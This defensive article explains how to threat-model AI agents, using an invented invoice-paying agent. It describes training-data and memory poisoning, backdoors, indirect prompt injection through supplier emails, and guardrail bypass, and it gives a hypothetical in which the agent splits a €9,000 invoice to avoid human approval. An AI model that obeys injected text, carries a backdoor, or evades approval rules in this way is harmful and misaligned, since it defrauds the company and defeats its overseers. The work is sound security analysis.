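# Threat analysis for AI agents: mapping training-data poisoning and guardrail bypass

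## What a threat analysis of an AI agent has to cover

Threat analysis of an AI agent means describing the agent, listing how someone could attack it, testing and ranking those attacks, and deciding what to do about them. An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that generates text one piece at a time, chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. The tools might send email, run code, query a database or move money, and anyone who can steer the model's text may be able to use them too.

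Threat analysis for AI agents grew out of threat modelling, which software engineers have practised for more than two decades. The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A representation can be a formal diagram or a sketch on a whiteboard. Much of the method applies to agents unchanged, but it is harder to apply to the data from which the model learned its behaviour and to the agent's guardrails, meaning any mechanisms intended to stop it from producing harmful output or taking a forbidden action.

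### How an agent turns text into action

Take an invented company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices (all figures for it are illustrative). One run goes like this:

1. A finance clerk gives the agent a goal: pay the invoices due this week. The surrounding software places the goal in the model's context, the text the model works from, next to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools.
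2. The agent reads. It opens a supplier's email, and the text of the attached invoice, for €4,200, joins the same context.
3. It plans. The model generates a few steps: find the purchase order, compare the amounts, pay.
4. It calls a tool. The model outputs the name of the payment tool, an amount and an account number, and ordinary software executes the call.
5. It observes the result. The bank's reply goes into the context, and the model generates the next step from there.
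6. It may write to memory, for example a note that this supplier bills monthly and that the account matched the records.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Updating state deserves more attention than it usually gets. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) separates short-term memory, which keeps track of a task while it runs, from a long-term store that remains after the task ends. A sentence that a supplier wrote in March can affect a payment in June if the agent saved it in the long-term store.

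An agent differs from a chatbot at step 4. If a chatbot gets an account number wrong, a person reads it and has a chance to catch the error. In the invoice run, the wrong number goes straight into the payment tool, which sends the money. Unless an engineer has added a check, the tool cannot distinguish a number from the company's records from one in a forged email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that applications may turn model output into commands and run them without human supervision. An agent also feeds each result back to the model, so one bad step affects the next.

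Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything executes it. How much damage a wrong output can do depends on the agent's tools. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the possible harm at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. By that measure, an invoice agent that releases payments is much more dangerous than one that only drafts them, even if both run on the same model, because an attacker could use it to get into the bank account.

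### The basic terms

A threat is something harmful that might happen. For the invoice agent, one threat is that the company pays a fraudster. A misplaced decimal point that turns €4,200 into €42,000 is also a threat, even though no attacker is involved. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* lists about twenty definitions, most of them variations on "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact organizational operations". One instead defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event. A team whose members use both senses will fill in its tables inconsistently.

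A vulnerability is the weakness that lets the harm occur. NIST's definitions of *vulnerability* cover weaknesses that someone exploits on purpose and those that an accident triggers. If the payment tool accepts any account number, that is a vulnerability. Once an engineer restricts the tool to approved accounts, fraudsters still want the money, but they need another way to get it.

The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can influence a system. NIST's definition also includes places where an attacker can extract data, which matters for an agent that holds suppliers' bank details. An entry point is one place where attacker-controlled content gets in. In *Template*, a form that Microsoft published for web applications, Meier, Mackman and Wastell (2005) ask the analyst to list the points where users and other programs supply data, including internal points where components communicate.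 Their examples include a logon page and a database procedure. For the invoice agent, the list would include the supplier's email and its attachment, the supplier database, the agent's own notes and the tool descriptions that the model reads. It would also have to include the files on which a developer trained the model, perhaps a year before the company bought it.

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha singles out two such boundaries, where outside content enters the model's context and where the model's output reaches software that will execute it. The supplier's email crosses the first at step 2 of the run, and the payment call crosses the second at step 4.

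The trusted computing base is the set of components that must be sound for the rest of the design to work. Dehghantanha's list for an agent includes the system prompt, the software that isolates the tools, the credential store, the pipeline that indexes a company's own documents, and the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that largely determine how the model behaves. An attacker who poisons the weights or the document index has therefore bypassed many of the checks at the trust boundaries.

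### The four questions

Threat modellers organise their work around four questions. Tufts University credits them to Adam Shostack's book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, asks, in substance:

- What are we working on?
- How could it go wrong?
- What will we do about each problem we find?
- Did we do a good job?

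People often begin a threat analysis with "What are we building?", and the older version in Packt's *How To Use This Book* opens with "What are you building?". Shostack now objects to "building" because it pushes a team to analyse the whole product, including decisions too expensive to reopen. On this view, each team does better to model the part it is changing and state its own perspective explicitly.

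That advice fits agents less well. At the invented company, one team might run the mailbox and another the memory store, while an outside developer trained the model. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. It gives no figures, but the invoice run makes the claim plausible, because the dangerous path runs from an email through the model to the bank, and no single team owns all of it. Each team can still model its own piece, as long as someone models the whole path.

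To work out what can go wrong, analysts can draw on published threat catalogues and their own knowledge of the system. The answer to the third question, what to do about a risk, need not be a technical fix. Shostack lists four options: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. A company could eliminate one risk by never giving the agent the power to change a supplier's bank details.

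The Manifesto changed the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?". Shostack sees why this appeals to organisations that are just starting, but doubts that anyone can easily assess what "good enough" is. This doubt is serious for an agent because some risk will remain whatever the team does. The team can make the question answerable by setting the standard before it tests anything. For instance, the invoice company might decide that the agent must never send more than €1,000 to an account that no employee has approved.

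### Poisoned training data, poisoned memory and guardrail bypass

In training-data poisoning, an attacker places examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This changes the model's weights before deployment. NIST attributes the exposure to developers of large models gathering text from a wide range of public sources, some of which attackers can tamper with. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. An invoice agent with a backdoor could handle thousands of invoices correctly and misdirect the one that contains the trigger.

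Memory poisoning is planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored notes or document store. It changes what the agent later reads but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker needs a way to write to the store, directly or through the agent, and gains an attack that persists. Dehghantanha rates an ordinary malicious prompt as lasting for a session, whereas poisoned content stays in the document index or memory that holds it.

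Guardrail bypass is any outcome that a guardrail was meant to stop but did not, whatever the cause. A cleverly worded request may have got past a filter, a developer may have forgotten to put a check on one of the tools, or the model's weights or the agent's notes may have been poisoned.

| | What changes | When it happens | Activation condition (what must happen before it takes effect) | Where the repair starts |
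|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | The model's weights | Before deployment | For a backdoor, the trigger appears in the input | The model and its training data |
| Memory poisoning | The agent's notes or documents | Usually while the agent is in use | The agent recalls or retrieves the planted item | The store, and whatever the agent derived from it |
| Guardrail bypass | Possibly nothing lasting | When the safeguard should have acted | Depends on the cause | The cause, once someone has found it |

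Dehghantanha groups training-time backdoors with the poisoning of memory and document indexes, because all of them give an attacker a lasting foothold. That grouping makes sense from the attacker's side, but the defender has to keep them apart because fixing one does not fix the others. Deleting every stored note does not remove a backdoor from the model's weights, and a replacement model will still read the false note that misled the old one.

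Training-data poisoning and guardrail bypass are also connected. A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is a guardrail stored in its weights, so an attacker who poisons the training data could make the model stop refusing whenever a trigger appears. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI includes backdoor poisoning among the ways to get around restrictions on a model's output. That is a reason to include this route in a threat analysis, but an analyst needs experiments to find out how often it works.

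A guardrail bypass can also lead to poisoned data. Suppose a supplier's email to the invoice agent contains an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which it then follows. The filter misses it, and the agent saves a false note about that supplier's bank account. Three weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, the agent uses the note, and the company pays a fraudster. An investigator who looks only at the day of the payment will miss the cause, because the invoice was genuine and the agent followed its records.

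### Why ordinary threat modelling is necessary but insufficient

An AI agent is software that runs on servers, holds passwords and calls other programs, so its threat analysis also has to cover attacks that have nothing to do with language models. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies abroad advise organisations to handle AI security inside their existing cyber security frameworks. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks for building such applications, and each flaw could let an attacker run code remotely. Meier and colleagues warned web developers in 2005 about processes with more privileges than they need. Giving an invoice agent full access to the bank account is the same mistake.

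The older method does not account for a component that takes instructions from whatever it reads. The clerk's goal, the developer's rules and the supplier's invoice all reach the model as text in one context. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* describes the result as blurred data and control paths, because the system can interpret natural language as instructions.

NIST compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because the two problems look alike but only SQL injection has a known fix. Engineers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, since it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), whoever wrote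 the text so far. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, which makes attacks harder but doesn't create a real boundary. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as engineers fixed SQL injection. A different model design could overturn this argument, but an analyst assessing an agent today should assume that it holds.

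The other difficulty is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so one clean test establishes very little. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice redirects the payment in 2% of runs, and that the runs are independent. A tester who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no failure. An attacker who sends 100 such invoices has about an 87% chance of at least one success. Microsoft notes that behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment.

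Traditional threat modelling allows for risks that remain, since Shostack's framework has room for accepting or transferring a risk. Microsoft is therefore unfair to the tradition when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can mitigate every risk completely, while AI threat modelling tries to limit the damage from failures. The difference is one of degree, because an agent's leftover risk is often in its central component and no patch removes it.

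David C says this makes the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with low privileges tricks it into using its high privileges on their behalf. The post recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would bar the invoice agent from paying anyone once it had opened a supplier's email, but the agent's job is to read those emails and pay the suppliers. The company would have to split the work, perhaps by having the agent prepare payments, a separate program check them against approved accounts, and a person release them. If the company cannot accept the remaining risk, David C advises that this may not be a good use for a language model.

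## Describing the system, its data and its possible attackers

The first of the four questions, what are we working on, calls for a written description that starts with the data behind the model and ends at the bank. An analyst can build it in six steps:

1. List the components.
2. Trace where the model and its data came from.
3. Draw how data moves between the components.
4. Mark the trust boundaries on the drawing.
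5. List what is worth protecting.
6. List the possible attackers by the access each one has.

The attackers come last because the analyst can read their access off the finished drawing.

### The invoice agent

The agent in this example belongs to an invented company, and all details are illustrative. It reads suppliers' emails and PDF invoices, searches a store of signed contracts to check prices, and keeps notes on each supplier. It can send email, make payments, and write to the ledger, which also holds the suppliers' bank account numbers. An outside developer wrote the plugin that turns PDFs into text.

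The model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights and run or change them. The company downloaded the model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 task traces. Each trace is the log of one past invoice, with the supplier's email, the steps a clerk took and the payment that followed. A data contractor cleaned the traces before training.

The agent has four guardrails:

- The model has learned to refuse some requests, such as paying an account that appears in no company record.
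- An input classifier, which is a smaller model, scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks what it flags.
- A policy check, which is ordinary software, compares the account number on each payment with the one in the ledger.
- A person must approve any payment above €5,000.

The payment tool also blocks any payment that would take the day's total above €20,000. An attacker who got past the first three guardrails could therefore send four payments of €5,000 a day without anyone's approval, or €100,000 in a five-day week. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is not such a task, so the company is taking a risk against their advice.

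### Listing the components

*AgentFlow* (2026), a method for analysing the code of agent programs, sorts their parts into six kinds: the agent, its prompts, its model, its capabilities (the tools and functions it can call), its memory, and its control policies (such as approval rules). The invoice agent has all six.

Software companies already keep a similar record for ordinary programs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". The inventory is nested because one component may contain others. When someone finds a flaw in a common library, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that library.

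The 2026 edition adds a hash for each component, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. If the hash of the downloaded weights matches the publisher's, the company knows it has the file the publisher released. But the hash would also match if someone had poisoned the publisher's training data. CISA also expects authors to mark missing information as unknown.

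CISA notes that AI systems may need further elements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a voluntary set that covers a model's lineage and training methods, the origin of each dataset, and the flow of data between components. The set has no separate element for prompts, tool descriptions or memory stores. The group also considered a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided against it.

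A list of dependencies leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous. As Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM*, it can show that an agent includes a browser library without showing whether the agent may send external email without approval. Their format adds the agent's permissions, prompts, memory, credentials, approval rules and logs to existing bills of materials. A company can record a prompt's hash and keep the text confidential.

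Dutta and Moharir report that their format covers 14 of 16 relevant properties, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and at most 2 for the two AI versions they compared. They chose the 16 properties themselves, so the score shows that the format has the right fields but gives little evidence about whether filling them in prevents attacks. Their software also identified all 33 test changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, such as a removed approval step. A company would get that benefit only if its records were accurate. If an engineer widens the payment tool's permissions and nobody updates the record, the software won't detect the change.

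Tool descriptions need their own entry because the model reads them when deciding what to do. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) warns that an outside tool server is more than an installed package, because the names, descriptions and parameters it supplies directly affect the agent's planning. A developer could change the agent's behaviour by rewriting one sentence of a description, and an inventory of code versions might not show the change.

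For the invoice agent, the first version of the record might look like this (entries illustrative):

| Component | What to record | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, version, hash, earlier models it derives from, training data | Hash matches the publisher's; training data unknown |
| Fine-tuning data | Source, dates, everyone who edited it | 5,000 traces from the company's own records; the contractor's edits unknown |
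| Prompts | Hash, owner, who can change them | Three engineers can change the system prompt |
| Tool descriptions | Exact text, author, last review | Staff wrote those for the ledger, email and payments; the plugin's developer wrote the fourth |
| Plugins | Developer, version, permissions, how updates arrive | The PDF plugin updates itself |
| Memory stores | Who can write, who reads, how long entries last | The agent writes supplier notes, which never expire |
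| Permissions and approvals | What each credential allows, which actions need a person | The ledger credential allows changes to bank details |

The last three rows already give the team something to fix, before anyone has thought about a particular attack.

### Tracing where the model and its data came from

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list allows for a model to have several producers, since different companies may carry out the first training, the later training and the fine-tuning. An analyst can work backwards from the model in use and ask, at each step, who could have changed the files and what record would reveal the change.

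The invoice agent's weights came from the company's own fine-tuning run, so the first step is to establish who could alter the files on that server. The 5,000 traces came from the company's mailbox and ledger through the contractor. A hash can't show whether the contractor cleaned the traces honestly, because even honest cleaning changes the files, so the company has to keep the originals and compare the two versions. It should also record that suppliers wrote the emails in the traces, so text from outside the company has already influenced the model.

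The company downloaded the model from a public repository. It should check that the publisher uploaded that copy, since anyone can repackage an open-weight model. The publisher had earlier trained the model on documents, many of them probably from the web, and the company may learn very little about them. It should enter "unknown" for whatever it can't find out and treat the gap as a source of risk.

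The input classifier also needs to be traced, because it too is a model with weights and training data. A team that traces only the main model could rely on a safeguard whose origin nobody has checked.

### Drawing the data flows and marking the trust boundaries

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, name seven main places where trust changes:

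- outside content enters the context
- retrieved documents reach the agent
- memory enters a new session
- the agent calls a tool
- the agent acts on the environment in which its code runs
- one agent passes something to another
- a developer takes a component from a public registry

The invoice agent works alone and does not write or run code, so two of these drop out. Its map also needs boundaries that the list lacks, above all the one where training traces become weights. The full map has ten:

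| | What crosses the boundary | Who may have influenced it | Why trust changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Downloaded weights, from the repository to the company's server | The publisher, and anyone whose text the publisher trained on | An outside file becomes the agent's central component |
| 2 | Task traces, into the fine-tuned weights | Suppliers, clerks, the data contractor | Examples become lasting behaviour |
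| 3 | A user's request, into the context | Anyone with a login | The agent may have more authority than the user |
| 4 | Emails and PDFs, into the context | Suppliers, anyone else who can send email, the plugin's author | Outside text joins the company's instructions |
| 5 | Stored contracts, into the context | Staff, and suppliers who drafted clauses | The store is internal, but outsiders wrote some of the text |
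| 6 | Supplier notes, into the context | Whoever influenced the agent when it wrote the note | Text from an old task affects a new one |
| 7 | Tool descriptions, into the context | The company's engineers, the plugin's author | A description can change which tool the agent picks |
| 8 | Model output, to the ledger, email and notes | Everyone above | Text becomes action under the company's authority |
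| 9 | A payment call, through the policy check to the bank | Everyone above, and anyone who can edit the ledger | Money leaves the company |
| 10 | A payment request, to the human approver | The agent, which writes the summary | A person relies on text that the model produced |

The map shows a design flaw. The policy check compares each payment with the account number in the ledger, but the agent can edit the ledger. An attacker who steers the agent could have it change a supplier's account number and then pay the invoice. The agent has permission for both steps, and the policy check would approve the payment. Removing the agent's permission to edit bank details would close this route.

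Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, draws a similar map of an agent that reads support tickets, queries a company database and sends email. Stevens based the example on setups common in client work, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often anything happens. Customers wrote some of the database fields, so a query to this internal system can return an outsider's text. The agent also emails the people who can write that text, so an attacker has a way to influence the agent and get data out. The invoice agent has the same loop because it reads suppliers' emails and can reply.

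A review that takes the components one at a time can miss attacks that pass through several of them. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes such a review of an AI office assistant. The mailbox has access controls, a filter checks retrieved documents, only authorised staff can reach the model, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes, yet a hostile email could still change what the assistant retrieves, then what it plans, then what it sends out. Schneider recommends picking an entry point and following one concrete attack through the whole system, asking at each step which control would stop it and what happens if that control fails.

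The analyst should also write times on the drawing. Truong-Le and colleagues record where an attack enters separately from what activates it, and weeks can pass between entry and activation, as with the false supplier note. For the supplier notes, the analyst should record when the agent can write an entry and when it will next read it. An attacker may have inserted data into the training traces before the company had an agent.

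### Listing what is worth protecting

Dehghantanha lists four kinds of asset: the sensitive data an agent can reach, its credentials, the machines and paid services it runs on, and the integrity of its behaviour. For the invoice agent, the data includes contract prices and suppliers' bank details, and the credentials include the one that gives access to the company's bank account. The list should also include the company's money and its ability to pay on time. An attacker could lose the company its suppliers' goodwill just by stopping the agent from working at the end of the month.

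The logs are easy to forget. ASD's ACSC describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The system records these actions under the agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the company notices the attack late. The invoice company should protect its logs from editing and make sure they record which email, note or tool result came before each payment.

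### Listing attackers by their access

It is tempting to sort attackers by motive or skill, but access is more useful because the analyst can check it against the map. Dehghantanha uses five classes: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent reads, people who tamper with its components, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on. Applied to the invoice agent, and with a row for harm that has no attacker, the list becomes:

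| Who | What access they have | Where they get in | Example of possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Sends emails, PDFs and draft contracts | The context, the notes and, through old emails, the training traces | The agent pays the wrong account |
| Outsider who can publish web text | None to the company's systems | Text that the publisher collects for training | The downloaded model contains a backdoor |
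| Data contractor | Reads and edits all 5,000 traces | The fine-tuning data | The fine-tuned model stops refusing when a trigger appears |
| Plugin author | Can update the PDF plugin and its description | The plugin's code, output and description | The agent receives a false account number |
| Insider | Can change prompts, payment rules or the ledger | Almost any component | The policy check approves a fraudulent account |
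| Hostile user | Can log in and give the agent tasks | The request | The agent reveals one supplier's prices to another |
| No attacker: the agent itself | Every tool and permission it has | No entry point needed | The agent avoids an approval rule to finish its task |

The supplier's row covers both dishonest suppliers and criminals who have broken into an honest supplier's mailbox. Such a criminal has the same access as a dishonest supplier, and can also read the genuine invoices and copy their style. The hostile user and the insider may both be employees, but the user can only type requests, while the insider can change the system. If a clerk's login also allows edits to the ledger, that clerk belongs in both rows.

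Attackers also differ in what they know. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) records each attacker's position and knowledge separately, distinguishing those who can inspect a model's internals from those who can only send it inputs. Because the invoice company chose an open-weight model, anyone who learns which one can download the base version and study it. They would not have the company's fine-tuned version, so an attack that works on the base model may fail against it.

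The last row, from the same survey, covers reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measure it learned from by means its developers did not intend. The survey lists the attacker's position for this class of failure as "None (emergent)". ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that must keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, and one of them is for €9,000. The agent could split it into two payments of €4,500, neither of which needs approval. The supplier is genuine and the amount is correct, but the agent has still bypassed a guardrail. A search for hostile instructions would find nothing, so the analyst has to consider what the agent might do with each permission while trying to finish an ordinary task.

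### What incomplete maps leave out

Some teams analyse only the chat interface, because it is the part of a language model they know best, so the only attacker they consider is the hostile user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* finds the same omission in systems that retrieve documents, whose designers prepare for hostile questions from users but not for hostile documents that attackers plant in the store. The invoice agent has hardly any chat to analyse, since a clerk types one line and almost everything else the model reads comes from suppliers, stored files and tools.

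The training history shows who had the chance to plant a backdoor, so leaving it out removes the web publisher and the data contractor from the list of possible attackers. Monitoring the agent in use does not make up for the omission. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* explains, a backdoor in the weights leaves no trail in the agent's memory, so an auditor could read every supplier note and find nothing wrong.

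The third common mistake is to draw a vendor's model as a single trusted box. The box may contain a base model from one company, further training by another company, a safety filter and instructions that the customer can't see, and the vendor may be able to change any of them without notice. The analyst should draw the parts separately where the vendor will describe them and mark the rest as unknown.

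## Listing the threats systematically

With the map finished, the team can take up the second of the four questions: how could it go wrong? The team can go through the map one component at a time, ask the same questions about each, and only then look at published work. This is more reliable than the common approach of asking a few people to list attacks, because they tend to name the ones they have read about and the list depends on who took part.

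### Crossing the components with the ways to attack them

For each component, the analyst lists the entry points and activation conditions, then asks which of the agent's capabilities an attacker would abuse and what the attacker would gain.

A false supplier note gets in through an email and takes effect when the agent recalls it. The most obvious threat is that the note leads the agent to use the payment tool to send money to an attacker. It could also lead the agent to email contract prices to an outsider, or to hold back payments because a supplier is supposedly in dispute. A team that considered only fraud would miss these last two threats.

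The number of combinations grows quickly. The company's record has eight kinds of component. If, for illustration, each had three entry points, two activation conditions, four capabilities and three goals, the team would face 8 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 576 combinations. Many are impossible. For example, a supplier cannot edit the system prompt. Many of the others describe the same attack in different words, so the team needs a rule for merging them.

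Truong-Le and colleagues had this problem when they counted attacks across their 98 sources. They recorded two attacks separately if the mechanism differed, or if a difference in the attacker's access, the entry point or the activation condition changed the process. Differences only in wording, the model attacked or the attacker's goal did not count. Under this rule, the three threats from the supplier notes become one entry with three possible impacts. A hidden instruction is also the same attack whether it arrives in an email or a PDF. A PDF that exploits a programming flaw in the plugin is a different attack, because it runs code and does not need the model to follow any text.

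It helps to write each surviving threat as a sequence. Truong-Le and colleagues use six stages: someone inserts the content, the agent comes across it, the model interprets it, the agent acts on it, the effect persists or spreads, and someone detects and repairs it. If the analyst can't fill in one of the first four, either the attack is impossible or the team doesn't yet understand that part of the system.

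### The invoice agent's register

After crossing and merging, the company's first threat register has eight rows (all details illustrative):

| | Threat | Entry point | Activation condition | Abused capability | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Poisoned web text in pretraining | Web pages that the model's publisher collected | A trigger appears in an invoice | Ledger and payment tools | The agent pays a fraudster |
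| T2 | A downloaded model with a backdoor | The publisher's files or the public repository | A trigger appears in the context | Any tool | The agent misdirects the payments that carry the trigger |
| T3 | Poisoned fine-tuning traces | The contractor's files, or suppliers' old emails | A trigger appears in the context | Ledger and payment tools | The model stops refusing suspicious requests |
| T4 | Instructions hidden in an invoice | An email or PDF | The agent reads the invoice | Ledger and payment tools | The agent pays up to €20,000 a day to a fraudster |
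| T5 | A poisoned supplier note | An email during an earlier task | The agent recalls the note | Memory, then the ledger and payment tools | The agent pays a fraudster weeks after the email |
| T6 | An altered tool description | An update to the PDF plugin | The model reads the description while choosing a tool | Contract search and email | Contract prices reach an outsider |
| T7 | Human approval of a misleading summary | The agent's summary, and any text that influenced it | A payment above €5,000 reaches the approver | The approver's authority | A person releases a fraudulent payment |
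| T8 | The agent exceeds its authority with no attacker | None | An ordinary goal conflicts with a rule | Payment tool | The agent splits a €9,000 invoice to avoid approval |

The columns for controls, evidence and owner stay empty at this stage. T1, T2 and T3 could look identical when a trigger fires, but they need separate rows because different people could have planted the backdoor and the company would have to search in different places. A web author can carry out T1 against an honest publisher. T2 requires control of the model's files or of the publisher's training, and the contractor can cause T3 without controlling either.

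Most of the payment frauds also involve changing the ledger so that a new account passes the policy check. The agent's permission to edit bank details is therefore more important than it looks in any single row.

### Checking the register against published catalogues

Crossing is limited by what the map contains and what the team can imagine. Published catalogues add other people's experience, but each has a different purpose and leaves something out.

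STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software, is the quickest check. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The analyst considers all six at each component and boundary. For the invoice agent, this reveals two threats that nobody has listed: an attacker who floods the mailbox with fake invoices on the last day of the month, and a clerk who denies having requested a payment when the logs cannot show who requested it.

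Huang (2025) argues in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE lacks the scope to cover data poisoning and the behaviour of autonomous agents. The criticism about data poisoning is a little harsh, because poisoned traces are a case of tampering, and an analyst who has drawn the training data on the map will find them. But STRIDE doesn't prompt the analyst to draw the training data. T8 also fits STRIDE's categories badly because they were meant for attacks.

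Huang's alternative is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The analyst divides the system into seven layers and looks for threats in each:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, meaning the stores and pipelines that supply the agent
3. Agent frameworks, the software used to build it
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability, which includes tests, logs and monitoring
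6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. The agent ecosystem, where the agent meets users, business applications and other agents

The analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to poison the agent's data store, which poisons the model's next update. Layers 5 and 6 are the most useful for the invoice company because they lead the analyst to two threats that have no row in the register. In one, an attacker alters the logs, and in the other, an attacker poisons the input classifier's training data.

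The lists inside the layers are uneven. Layer 7 has 13 threats, including manipulation of agent marketplaces and pricing, which don't apply to an internal invoice agent. Prompt injection is missing from all seven lists, and Huang names it as a threat only in a later passage on conversational agents. A team that worked through the layers mechanically could therefore miss T4.

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that applies the layers to an agent's code. On a sample agent with five tools, it mapped 24 assets and 169 data flows and reported 9 threats. One was an exposed credential, which Leath and Huang say every scanner catches. A more useful result was a path from a user's message, through the model, to shell commands and a database, with no checks along it. They built the tool themselves and did not compare it with a careful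 STRIDE analysis, so the example shows that the method can work, but not that it finds more threats than STRIDE. The tool also scans only layers 1 to 3 in depth. For the invoice agent, it might flag the ledger permission, but it would not find what the contractor did to the traces from code alone.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is most useful for settling terms. It classifies attacks by when they occur in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps distinguish poisoned traces from a poisoned note. It does not provide a procedure for examining one company's tools and permissions. It covers deliberate attacks, so T8 does not fit naturally into it.

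### Lists of known attacks on agents

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a short list of risks for teams that need somewhere to start. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, published it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 people. OWASP tied entries to incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a means of leaking data. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the ten names, which match the register as follows:

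| OWASP entry | Where it appears for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T4 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | T4 and T6 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The ledger credential, which has no row |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T2 and T6, and arguably T3 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | A flaw in the PDF plugin, which has no row |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | T5 |
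| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Does not apply, since the agent works alone |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false note that leads to many wrong payments |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | T7 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | T8 |

T1 is missing from the right-hand column because none of the ten entries names training-data poisoning. A team that used only this list could overlook poisoning from the years before its agent existed. OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for language-model applications and intends people to use the two lists together. ASI10 also matches T8 only loosely. Lasso, a security vendor, attributes rogue agents to misconfiguration, poor monitoring or compromised components, but the invoice agent could split a payment even if every component worked properly.

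*ATLAS* (2026), a public knowledge base from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives more detail. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as gathering information, getting in, staying in and causing damage. Each tactic lists techniques for achieving that aim. Many entries link to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so a security team can describe a stolen password and a poisoned note in the same terms.

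Several MITRE techniques closely match threats in the register. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* includes getting a model to save instructions or preferences to memory, which covers T5. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which an attacker compromises a harmless tool that the agent already uses, corresponds to T6. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* involves placing documents where an agent's tool will retrieve them. These documents may contain false information rather than instructions. The invoice agent searches contracts that suppliers helped to draft, so the team should either widen T5 to cover the contract store or add a separate row for the store.

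ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, a feature that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A "realized" grade does not indicate how often such incidents occur. Analysts should record which version of ATLAS they used, because MITRE now releases updates monthly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of a joint project.

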